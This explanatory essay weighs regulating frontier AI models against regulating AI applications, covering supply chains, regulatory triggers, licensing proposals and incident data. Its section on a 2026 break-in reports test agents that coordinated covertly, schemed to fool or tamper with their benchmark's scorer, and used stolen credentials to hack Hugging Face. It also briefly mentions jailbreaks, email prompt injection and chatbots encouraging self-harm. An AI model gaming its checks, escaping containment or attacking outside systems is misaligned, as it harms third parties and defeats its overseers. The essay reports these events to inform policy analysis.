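# Regulating frontier AI models, AI applications, or both

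## What can a rule on AI apply to?

AI regulations are laws that govern how companies build AI systems and how people and organisations use them. Much of the recent debate concerns foundation models, which a company trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A frontier model is a foundation model that is among the most capable at the time. Lawmakers disagree about whether rules should apply to frontier models and the companies that build them, to particular uses of AI such as hiring, lending and medicine, or to both.

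People disagree about whether to regulate frontier models, applications, or both partly because the company that trains a model is often not the one that uses it to make decisions about people, and several other companies may be involved between them.

### From the model to the person

Early machine learning mostly happened inside a single organisation, which collected the data, trained the model and used the result. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this work came to be divided among several organisations over two decades, and quickly after 2022, when general-purpose models meant that businesses no longer had to train powerful models of their own. One of its examples is an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the language model, another adapts it for medical use, and two hospitals supply the records used to adapt it. The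 app therefore involves four organisations, not counting those that provide the chips and computing power.

The full network is much larger. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model developers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their data omit private deals and are densest around those 36 developers. The roles that matter most here are the developer, the host, the application builder and the deployer, and one firm can fill several of them. OpenAI, for example, trains and hosts its models and also runs ChatGPT.

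The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model. It chooses the training data and the amount of computation, shapes how the model responds to requests, and decides when to release it and on what terms. It also knows the results of its own tests. Developers tell the public very little about what happens after release. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they scored 15% on average for openness about downstream impact in a 2024 transparency index, their lowest-scoring area.

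The host runs the model on its servers and handles incoming requests. Microsoft, for example, has hosted a model from the French developer Mistral. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses this arrangement to show who holds which information. The host receives usage data, though its customers often expect it to keep the data private. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can host it, and no single company sees all the traffic.

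The application builder turns the model into a product with a purpose, such as ranking job applicants. It may train the model further on specialised data, and it can write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. The builder knows what the product is for and can see how customers use it, but it depends on the developer. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an update to the underlying model can break the product. The builder may be unable to undo the change without finding another supplier.

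The deployer is the last in the chain. It is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. A recruiter decides which applications go through the tool, how much weight the ranking gets and whether a person looks at the rejected ones. The deployer is closest to the applicants and has the best chance of noticing that something has gone wrong, but finding out why is harder. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a model that begins to show bias against some group. Each company in the chain can see only the system prompt it wrote itself, so none can tell whether its own instructions, another company's or the combination caused the bias.

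More disclosure would help with this but probably not solve it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, but also that a company may not know it has created a risk. Some risks come from how several companies' components interact and may not appear until someone uses the finished system.

### Three kinds of trigger

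A legislature has to decide which fact along this chain triggers a rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish three possible triggers and use two American bills that never became law as examples.

A model-based rule applies because of some property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, after an amendment, more than $100 million to train.

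A use-based rule applies to an AI system because of what people use it for, regardless of the underlying model. For example, Texas's HB 1709, under active consideration until March 2025, would have covered AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare.

An entity-based rule applies to a company because of some property of the company itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach for frontier AI, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare it with finance, where American law regulates many banks and insurers as firms because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation goes product by product, since a pill that has left the factory does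 not usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does later.

A rule's trigger does not determine what the rule requires. A statute could use training computation to identify a model, then regulate how its developer vets employees or guards trade secrets, which have little to do with that model in particular. Hybrid oversight, the usual name for regulating both models and applications, has one set of rules for frontier models or their developers and another for high-impact uses.

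A separate choice is how many sectors a rule covers. A horizontal rule, such as the EU's AI Act, applies across all sectors. A sector rule applies in one field, and its enforcer is normally an authority that oversaw that field long before AI, such as a medicines agency or a banking supervisor.

### Before the harm or after it

Some duties apply before anything has gone wrong. A law may require a developer to document its model, to test it, or to get approval before releasing it. Approval is by far the strictest of these. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require it. The bill would forbid a developer to deploy an advanced model commercially until the model met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A bipartisan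 draft from June 2026 would be milder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check their safety practices twice a year, and that those that failed to comply with the audit requirements or made material misrepresentations would face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

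Liability applies after somebody suffers harm, when a court decides who was responsible and that party pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes California's pending case against OpenAI, over breaches by AI models and agents that the company operated, as a test of how well existing law can do this. Senator Lindsey Graham contrasted the two approaches at a May 2023 hearing, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence, whereas someone who buys a ladder that doesn't work can sue its maker. He also noted that ladders have standards, so the ladder example involves some of both approaches.

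SB 1047 also combined them. It would have required developers to submit safety plans in advance, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe.

Use-based rules divide in the same way. A recruiter might have to assess its ranking tool for bias before switching it on, or might face a discrimination claim later. Applicants can bring that claim only if they know enough to do so, and those who are rejected may never learn that a model ranked them. In September 2023, the Office of Senator Blumenthal and Senator Hawley jointly published a framework for federal legislation under which companies would have to give notice when they use AI to make decisions, particularly adverse ones, and people would have a right to human review.

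### One model, three uses and an old formula

Suppose a large developer trains a language model with enough computation, and spends enough money overall, to meet the triggers described above. A recruiter uses the model to rank job applicants. A hospital uses it for advice on which patients to treat first. Someone asks a chatbot that runs on it for help making a dangerous pathogen more infectious. Meanwhile, a lender decides on loans with a small scoring model that its staff fitted years ago to data on a few thousand past customers. In the table, SB 1047, HB 1709 and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording are examples of the three kinds of rule.

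| Case | Model-based rule | Use-based rule | Entity-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Covers the model underneath, but the duties concern catastrophes only | Applies once the tool has this use; requires an impact assessment and a risk management plan | Covers the developer's conduct, not the recruiter's |
| Advising on triage | As for job applicants | As for job applicants, if the advice affects access to care | Covers the developer's conduct, not the hospital's |
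| Request about a pathogen | Requires the developer to plan tests and safeguards in advance | Does not apply, since nobody is deciding on access to a job or service | Can cover the developer's testing, security and deployment practices |
| Lender's old scoring model | Does not apply; training took far too little computation | Applies, with the same duties as for job applicants | Does not apply; the lender is not a large AI developer |

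The recruiter's case shows that a rule can cover a model without protecting the person affected by its output. SB 1047's duties concerned "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A biased ranking or a bad triage recommendation harms one person at a time and would have fallen well below that threshold. A model-based rule with different duties could help indirectly. For example, the framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require developers to tell the companies that deploy their models about training data, limitations and accuracy, and a hospital could use that information to decide whether to rely on a triage tool.

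How early in a process a use-based rule applies depends on how it is worded. HB 1709 defined "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, it might have covered the social media algorithm that determines who sees a job advertisement, long before anyone ranks the applications.

In the pathogen case, a use-based rule has no recruiter or hospital to apply to, only a person typing into a general chatbot. A legislature can forbid the use itself, but that prohibition falls on the person asking. Rules on the model or its developer apply earlier, to whether the company tested the model for this kind of help, trained it to refuse, and monitors for repeated attempts. The company can monitor only while it, or a host it deals with, runs the model. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model privately, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026)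 lists open-weight models among the difficulties for entity-based governance.

Frontier rules don't cover the lender's formula, though it can still treat applicants unfairly. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who were sympathetic to frontier rules, cautioned in a summary of expert workshops on frontier regulation that algorithmic discrimination and several other harms "do not primarily arise from the most advanced AI systems". HB 1709 would have applied to the lender because it defined AI to include narrow systems that perform one task. A banking regulator's fair-lending rules might also apply, whether or not anyone considers the formula AI.

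### How the question arose

The EU first proposed to regulate AI by its uses. In April 2021 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted "specific uses of AI" into four levels of risk, with bans at the highest level and mandatory requirements for high-risk systems at the next. A general chatbot fits no single level, because its makers do not build it for one purpose. National governments saw some of this difficulty early, and a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) included a new article on general-purpose AI systems. The problem became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Commission's 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, and by mid-April 2023 members of the European Parliament were racing to update it. In June the Parliament adopted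 a position that put obligations on general-purpose models themselves.

US senators heard competing answers at the hearing of 16 May 2023, where Graham spoke about ladders. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses rather than the technology itself. Their positions overlapped, though. When Graham pressed Montgomery on whether AI tools should need a licence, she answered "some of them, potentially, yes", and Altman said that users and the companies building on a model share responsibility with its developer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and a cabinet-level body to oversee AI.

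People who want rules on frontier models or their developers argue that the gravest dangers come from a model's capabilities, and that the developer is the one who can test for those capabilities and change them. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, describes a proposal by four senators that follows this reasoning. The proposal would cover only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from the largest and most advanced models.

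People who want rules on uses argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. They therefore think the law should apply where "technology meets society", as Montgomery put it in the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing.

People who favour regulating both models and applications argue that one kind of rule doesn't remove the need for the other, because they address different harms and bind different companies. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 is an early proposal of this type. It would require a licence from companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and from those whose models are used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. It would also let people sue when an AI system violates their civil rights or privacy.

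## Why regulate the most capable models directly?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out why a government might want rules on frontier models and what those rules could contain. It appeared two months after Sam Altman suggested licensing to the Senate, and its 24 authors came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It focused on models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control through deception. The authors didn't think any model in use in 2023 had reached that point, but they wanted duties to begin earlier, while developers were still finding out whether a model was that dangerous.

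### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues call the first difficulty the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add computation and data, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Their examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute this, partly because an all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look like a jump. The policy argument probably holds either way, because nobody can test a general model on everything it might do, so a developer can also miss an ability that grew gradually.

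A model's abilities also change after release. Users discovered that language models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. Customers can train a model further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or other software. A developer's test results can therefore go out of date even if the model itself stays the same.

The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably control what a released model does. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. Some requests are harmful only because of facts the developer never sees, such as whether a request for persuasive writing comes from a company or a propagandist.

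The proliferation problem is that models spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Developers can also copy the ideas behind a model, though this takes longer. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that other developers commonly match or improve on a new result within one or two years.

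The problems are worse in combination. A developer may release a model without knowing everything it can do. Some users get past the safeguards, and criminals or hostile governments may have copies before anyone notices. A rule that applies when a bank or hospital adopts the model does not cover those users. Anderljung and colleagues accept that sector rules are valuable, but conclude that the law also has to cover development, release and what happens afterwards.

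### Harms that belong to no sector

One common proposal would leave AI to existing authorities, with aviation regulators handling AI in aircraft and medical regulators handling medical AI. *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), a brief from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, attributes this idea to IBM and Nvidia, among others. The brief accepts that the approach made sense when nearly every AI system had one narrow job. But general-purpose models have many uses, and a request for help with a pathogen, or a system that escapes its developer's control, may fall outside every existing regulator's field. The brief therefore recommends a central regulator, with requirements that get stricter as models become more capable.

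Jérémie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, made a similar argument to Canada's Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT, and that trying to regulate such a system one application at a time was a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He limited this argument to the more extreme risks, which he said "irreducibly, come from the model". For other risks he wanted rules on applications, and he called the two approaches "deeply complementary".

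Businesses that use a model are also often poorly placed to check it. A hospital can test a triage tool on the records of past patients, but it usually can't find out why the underlying model behaves as it does. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that evaluators study the activity inside a model to trace the causes of bad behaviour, which requires access that a customer renting the model over the internet normally lacks. A hospital also has no reason to test whether its triage tool could design a pathogen, and it probably has no staff who could run such a test.

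A rule on the developer can also be more efficient. If the developer trains a model to refuse to help with weapons, every product built on that model starts with the protection. Otherwise, each application builder would have to add its own filter, and some wouldn't. The Center for AI Policy adds that a central regulator would keep agencies from duplicating one another's work. These gains arise only where the unwanted behaviour is much the same across applications. Fairness in ranking job applicants depends on the job, the applicants and employment law, so a single rule for the developer can't replace the rules for recruiters.

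### Standards, reporting and licences

Anderljung and colleagues start with standards, because a regulator can't enforce good practice until somebody has defined it. They want AI researchers, safety and ethics experts, academics and consumer representatives to write the standards, possibly with a government body coordinating. Regulators would also need to know what developers are doing, which they could learn through mandatory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest activities, licences.

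The proposed standards would have a developer test each model for dangerous capabilities and assess how reliably it does what its users and developer intend. Outside experts would also examine the model, with enough access and time to do it properly. The developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment after release, perhaps every three months. The results would determine how the developer could release the model, roughly as follows.

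| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Releases it with no extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches for new dangers, for example for 12 months |
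| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict pathogens that evade them | Checks customers' identities, limits further training and forbids some applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not release it, protects it from theft and considers deleting it |

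A licence would let a regulator check this before release. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences to deploy a model widely, which resemble the approval a drug needs before it goes on sale, and licences to develop one. They think a deployment licence may not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release, developers often use new models internally first, and some models may never go on general release. A development licence could require secure storage of the weights and a risk assessment before training starts. There are precedents in the United States, where experimental aircraft need a special certificate and laboratories must register before handling certain dangerous pathogens.

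*Certified Safe* (2024) turns the idea into a detailed procedure, which it calls approval regulation. Under such a scheme a company can't sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that the product is safe. The proposal mostly follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of training computation applies for permission to train. It describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how the model's capabilities will progress, and shows that its security measures are in place.
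2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write down what the model must satisfy before release. The regulator sets the requirements and the developer plans an experiment for each.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

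The history of drug regulation shows that approval is meant to stop companies from selling products without evidence that they are safe. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

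But drug and aircraft regulators know fairly well what to test, which is a big advantage. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges for an AI regulator. The first two are writing a complete set of requirements for safe release and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. A third is that a computation threshold may catch models that are safe. The other two are keeping the burden on developers low and stopping them from using unapproved models, including inside their own companies.

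### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how it happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

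OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, which named flaws that couldn't be exploited. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could all install software from the same internal repository, where they noticed traces of one another's activity and started leaving messages.

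About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check. The agents organised large projects to fool or tamper with the scorer, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of them. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answers.

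OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. KQED reported that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

Rules on sectoral uses would not have applied to the incident, since it didn't involve uses such as hiring, lending or treating patients. Requiring a licence before deployment might not have helped either, because one of the models involved was still unreleased, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Conditions on development could have covered the incident, for instance by setting standards for how a company isolates and monitors agents during tests.

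This is awkward for supporters of frontier rules because the agents were taking the kind of dangerous-capability test that those rules would require. Anderljung and colleagues did say that such tests should be performed safely, in isolated environments where necessary. A law that required tests of hacking ability without setting containment standards could make another escape more likely.

A frontier law also may not cover an event like this. California already had SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a state emergency-services official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is "far from clear" whether the hack triggered the reporting duties in any of the state frontier laws. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI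 did disclose the incident to the EU's AI Office.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then turned to older, more general law. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models. OpenAI replied that the suit singles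 it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

These are allegations, but the suit shows that a state can act against a developer without a statute written for AI. It also shows the limits of acting after the fact. Bonta filed four months after the attack, and he says OpenAI still hasn't told him about all the incidents it knows of. According to the complaint, company officials had told his office that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

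The outside investigators depended on OpenAI as well. They worked on its premises for six days at its invitation. OpenAI defined the period they could study and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say it was very forthcoming and, except where they note otherwise, redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But it could have declined to invite anyone. A reporting duty like the one Anderljung and colleagues propose would entitle a regulator to some of this information.

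Such a duty might have a drawback. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules which "unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting" could leave governments and companies knowing less. That seems a good reason to keep penalties low for companies that report and high for those that conceal. It's a weaker argument against having a duty, since voluntary reporting leaves the decision to the company with the most to lose from disclosure.

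### What the critics dispute

Many people doubt that the gravest risks are well enough established to justify special rules. In 2023 the case for such rules rested largely on extrapolation from weaker models, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged "ongoing debate about the nature and scope of these risks". Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that people often dismissed predictions that AI systems might escape control as hypothetical or alarmist. That is much harder to do now. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune that the hacking incident was unintended, had no human in the loop and "caused real-world harm".

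The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate and attack an outside company without anyone telling them to, but it isn't evidence that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. The damage also fell far short of the mass casualties that some frontier bills are meant to prevent. After July 2026, someone could reasonably accept new rules on testing and containment and still think that licensing every frontier model goes too far. Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could be excessive.

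Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to regulate while the risks remain poorly understood. Lawmakers would start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improves. Schuett and colleagues admit that principles give developers less certainty than specific rules and cost more to enforce. The approach also needs regulators who can tell good safety practices from poor ones. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators' expertise is currently limited, and they want governments to build it urgently. Without that expertise, the principles might have little effect.

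Another worry is that licensing would protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and long approval processes more easily than newcomers can. It does look suspicious that OpenAI's chief executive suggested licensing and that its staff helped to write the best-known case for it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can increase the power of incumbents. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before a regulator's staff can take jobs in the industry. *Certified Safe* points out that few companies can afford to train models this powerful, so few would need approval. That should reassure start-ups that build small models or products on top of someone else's, but it doesn't help a new company that wants to train a frontier model and would have to pay for the approval process too.

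*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted a stronger version of a law it had opposed. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or it may be able to bear the cost of compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. Both may be true, but neither is evidence for or against the stronger law.

The most serious technical objection is that testing a model by itself may reveal little about the harm it will do in use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor summed up this view as "AI safety is not a model property", and Anderljung and colleagues agree that risk often depends on context. Hugging Face ran into a version of the problem when it tried to use American models to trace the attack against it. The models' safety guardrails hindered the investigation, the Washington Examiner reported, and Hugging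 Face had to use a Chinese model instead.

The attack also partly supports the objection. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, often because some took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the group. A test of one agent in a properly sealed environment would probably have missed this. Anderljung and colleagues propose giving outside testers realistic conditions and continuing to monitor models after release. These measures would help, but the tests still couldn't reproduce every situation.

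Still, OpenAI controlled almost all of the context that mattered in July 2026. It chose how many agents to run, connected them to a shared repository and decided how closely to monitor them. The incident is therefore a better argument for regulating how frontier developers test and run their systems than for certifying each model as safe.

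## Which harms do rules on frontier models miss?

Stricter rules on how OpenAI tests its agents would not help a patient whose hospital underestimates how ill she is, or a family that a tax office wrongly suspects of fraud. Frontier rules miss harms like these either because the AI system involved is far too small to meet any threshold, or because the law covers the model but its duties concern only catastrophes.

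### Small systems with a long reach

American health systems use prediction software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its users treated as a measure of illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

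Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of the industry and say it affected millions of patients.

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they pay back everything they had received. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because officials also enforced the benefit rules so strictly that a small paperwork mistake could cost a family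 its whole entitlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme barely counts as AI. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income, and the agency would then send her a bill. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

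*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists more recent complaints of this kind. One is an allegation from January 2026 that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. Another is that facial verification failures reportedly interrupted people's access to social grants in South Africa. These are allegations and press reports, so they are much weaker evidence than the Australian court's findings. But a rule for the largest AI developers would not apply to Eightfold, which sells recruitment software.

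The Dutch and Australian systems did so much damage because government agencies used them. A welfare agency can apply one bad formula to every claimant in the country, and claimants can't switch to another agency.

### Everyday harms from the largest models

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on questions that voters commonly type into Google. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that one in three of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's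 Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). A separate review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found that top chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48% (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

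Frontier laws apply to several of the companies behind these chatbots. But a missed registration deadline falls far short of a catastrophe as those laws define it, even if it happens to thousands of people. A legislature could fill this gap by adding a duty about accuracy, without changing which companies the law covers. The large differences in accuracy between chatbots suggest that companies can improve it.

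Harm to young people who use chatbots for company is more serious and harder to measure. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer conversation and emotional support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from Replika users, which found six types of harm, including verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and violations of privacy. According to the report, most AI safety frameworks leave out harms that arise from a continuing relationship with a chatbot. In a 2025 American survey, 52% of teenagers said they regularly used AI companions. Families have brought wrongful-death lawsuits over suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots.

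Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to estimate how often chatbots handle such conversations badly. They cite the survey of teenagers, but their estimate covers American users of all ages:

1. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to their estimate of everyone in the United States using a chatbot, which rose from 34 million people a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. That gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
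3. They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The rate was about 60% until July 2025, and then fell to 20% and later 8% as OpenAI updated its models.

The result is about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third, but so many more people were using chatbots that the total still rose by two thirds. These figures are rough and probably too high, since OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Still, their estimate is in the millions, and they found only 12 entries for the same problem in the AI Incident Database for 2025.

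### What share of recorded harms would a frontier law reach?

The roundup that lists the Eightfold allegation comes from the AI Incident Database, the best-known public record of harm from AI. The database had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Its editors added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which Atherton sorted into groups.

| Group | Entries | Example |
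|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political influence | 25 | Fabricated campaign scenes in Kosovo |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | Invented citations in court filings |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A robotaxi that entered a flooded road |
| Sexual images | 12 | Fake nude pictures of school students |
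| Privacy, reputation and other misuse of synthetic media | 12 | A false image of a fire at a school |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 11 | A chatbot that allegedly reinforced a man's delusions |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Public authorities and civil rights | 8 | An arrest after a false facial-recognition match |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | The allegation against Eightfold |

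Only the 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity resemble the harms that frontier laws address. Judging by their titles, two fit well: the break-in at Hugging Face and a test in which an Anthropic model reportedly posted details of a security exploit on public websites. Most of the rest are less serious, such as an agent that reportedly tried to delete someone's emails. A frontier law would therefore reach roughly 1% of these entries if only those two count, and 7% if all 11 do. The share might even be zero, since a California official thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

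At least 23 of the 148 entries name Claude, Gemini, Grok, Copilot, ChatGPT or another OpenAI model in their titles. This suggests that around one entry in six involves a company that frontier laws probably cover, but most of those entries describe harms the laws don't address.

Use-based rules would cover more harms, but far from all of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 35% of incidents in an earlier version of the database as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and 3% as prohibited. A language model did the classifying, so these figures are approximate, and a law that covers an incident wouldn't necessarily have prevented it. About a quarter of all the incidents concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Frontier laws and bias audits for employers do little to stop criminals from using cloned voices.

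These percentages don't measure how common each harm is. Atherton warns against reading the groups that way, and says Kosovo appears so often because he searched its local press. The database is also skewed towards English-language news and highly visible events. One entry can represent one victim or many. The 12 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 represented somewhere between 10,000 and 110,000 instances. The rise in the totals is also hard to interpret, because OECD figures from a separate monitor show incidents falling as a share of all AI news.

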